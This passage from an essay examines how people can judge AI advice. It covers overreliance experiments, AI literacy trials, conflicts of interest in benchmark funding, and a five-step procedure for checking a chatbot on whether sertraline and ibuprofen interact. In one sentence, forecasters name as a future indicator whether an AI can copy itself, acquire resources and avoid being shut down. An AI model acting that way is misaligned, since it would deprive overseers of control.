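Giving people a reason to be careful helps, but not enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy raised their share of right answers from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people got right without the AI.

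### Teaching people about AI

A 2025 study by Tully and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people with lower AI literacy (knowledge of how AI works and how to use it) were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to rely on them.

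These results show only that people who know more about AI are warier of it, not that lessons about AI would make them better judges of its reliability. A wary person may still reject right answers as often as wrong ones. Knowledge may also bring overconfidence. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

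Trials of explanations alone have been disappointing. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a trial in which some final-year school students were randomly assigned to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the trial, the text did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions, so by the standard above it made their judgment worse.

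Other trials measure how much people think they have learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neither the literacy ratings nor the trust ratings measure whether participants could spot a wrong answer.

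Lessons seem to work better when people practise judging answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, assessed the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to work on science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts were too vague to work well.

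Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, while other pupils accepted 67%. With well-written prompts the figures were 74% and 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a vague prompt led to a poor reply, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the later session. The two groups may have differed from the start, and nobody knows whether the skill lasted.

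Telling people where a particular system fails also looks promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing an AI's failures helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites similar work by Chiang and Yin, whose trained participants relied on AI models when the models performed well and held back when the output was doubtful. But such lessons are difficult to keep up to date as the models change.

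### Better evidence from the people who explain AI

Companies and critics could describe AI's failures themselves, but a message that gives both sides can still be propaganda. In a 1999 review of persuasion experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that included an objection and a reply to it were more persuasive, on average, than messages that left the objection out. This makes the technique attractive to sellers, who can choose an objection that is easy to answer. A two-sided message about AI would help listeners more if it listed which tasks the system does well and badly, with an error rate for each.

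*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, especially when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. These experiments concerned figures in the news, such as unemployment, but they suggest that AI testers could report an error rate of "10% to 14%" without losing much of their readers' trust. Whether the figure describes success or failure may also matter. In a medical experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when the researchers stressed its risk of error than when they stressed its accuracy.

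Benchmark scores also need to be explained in terms non-experts can understand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what a score of 85% on a standard benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

Testers with no product to sell can publish bad results without losing customers, but they still depend on funders. A government that funds tests may also want AI companies to invest in the country, and a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming results. Sometimes the funder is an AI company. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Testers may also depend on companies for early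 access to new models, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies.

A funder's stake isn't always a reason to dismiss a result. Several of the researchers on the Warren study worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot, so the finding that confidence labels do little goes partly against the company's interests.

Opponents can also work together to find out what would narrow their disagreement. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither estimate had changed much. But the groups identified questions whose answers would bring them closer, such as whether independent evaluators find before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire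 resources and avoid being shut down. Non-experts can watch for the answers without understanding the whole argument.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI changes society very fast. In 2025, some of its authors wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the change to be slow. They agreed that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks and might still fail regularly at mundane tasks. Each side conceded a point the other usually stresses, which makes their joint statement more informative than either side's usual case.

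The same method would suit narrower questions. For example, a company and a critic could agree in advance on 500 tax questions to ask an AI, how to grade the answers, and what error rate would make each of them reconsider. Their agreement would give the public a better starting point, though no experiment seems to have tested whether reading such an agreement helps people judge AI better.

### A procedure for one question

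Suppose someone who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, has a sore back and wants to know whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well. Some people say chatbots are excellent at medicine, and others say they are dangerous. The person could take five steps, some better supported by evidence than others. Nobody appears to have tested all five together.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
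| Narrow the claim to one product and one task | Partial: people caught more errors when researchers told them where an AI fails, but they did not have to work this out themselves |
| Find a dated test of that task | No trials; the reason for it is that models change quickly |
| Look for admissions against interest | No trials; the reason for it is Bayes' rule |
| Try cases with known answers | Mixed: practice seemed to help the pupils in the study by Clerc and colleagues, but people in the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues trusted a chatbot more after probing it, whatever they found |
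| Match the checking to the cost of an error | Partial: using other sources helped in the 2023 medical experiment, but the rule about cost rests on arithmetic |

The claim that "chatbots are good at medicine" is too broad to test. Lin suggests asking which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably, and specifying the tools it has. A testable claim would be that a particular version of a chatbot, with web search on, can reliably determine whether two named medicines are safe together for a person of a given age and medical history. Success in a medical exam or at diagnosis is evidence about different tasks from this one.

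A useful test report would include the product's name, the date and the number of pairs of medicines tested. In 2023, Al-Ashwal and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI and Bard with standard tools for checking drug interactions, and found large differences between the chatbots. All four are now out of date. Someone who can find nothing newer should treat the current error rate as unknown rather than use the old one.

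The person could look for an admission against interest, such as a company document reporting that the model misses certain interactions, or a prominent critic of medical chatbots conceding that they now catch the common ones.

The person can then test the chatbot on six drug pairs whose answers appear in official leaflets, and should write down the right answers first. Some pairs should be dangerous, such as warfarin with ibuprofen or simvastatin with clarithromycin. Others should be ordinary, such as paracetamol with amoxicillin, because otherwise a chatbot that called every combination dangerous would get every answer right.

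A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would get all six right about 74% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time would do so about 12% of the time. Six right answers are therefore good evidence that a chatbot isn't poor, but they hardly distinguish 95% reliability from 99%. Well-known pairs are also probably easier than rare ones. Asking the real question several times in separate chats also helps. In tests on medical questions, agreement between a model's repeated answers was a better guide to whether they were correct than its stated confidence, though a model can repeat the same mistake.

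The last step is to compare the time checking takes with the harm an error could do. Suppose a call to a pharmacist takes ten minutes, and that if the chatbot wrongly calls a combination of medicines safe, there is a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm, which the person would give up 1,000 hours to avoid. An error is then as bad, on average, as losing 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, so the call is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 10/1,200, or about 0.8%. To be reasonably sure that the chatbot's error rate is lower than that, the person would need to see about 360 right answers in a row on similar questions.

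So they should call the pharmacist, whoever is right about chatbots in general. Taking sertraline and ibuprofen together raises the risk of bleeding, especially in the stomach, and the danger is greater for older people and those who have had an ulcer. A chatbot's answer might cover the interaction but miss the ulcer. The chatbot can still help by listing what to tell the pharmacist. If it advises against the ibuprofen, waiting for the call only means some more back pain, but the person should not stop taking the sertraline on a chatbot's advice, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.
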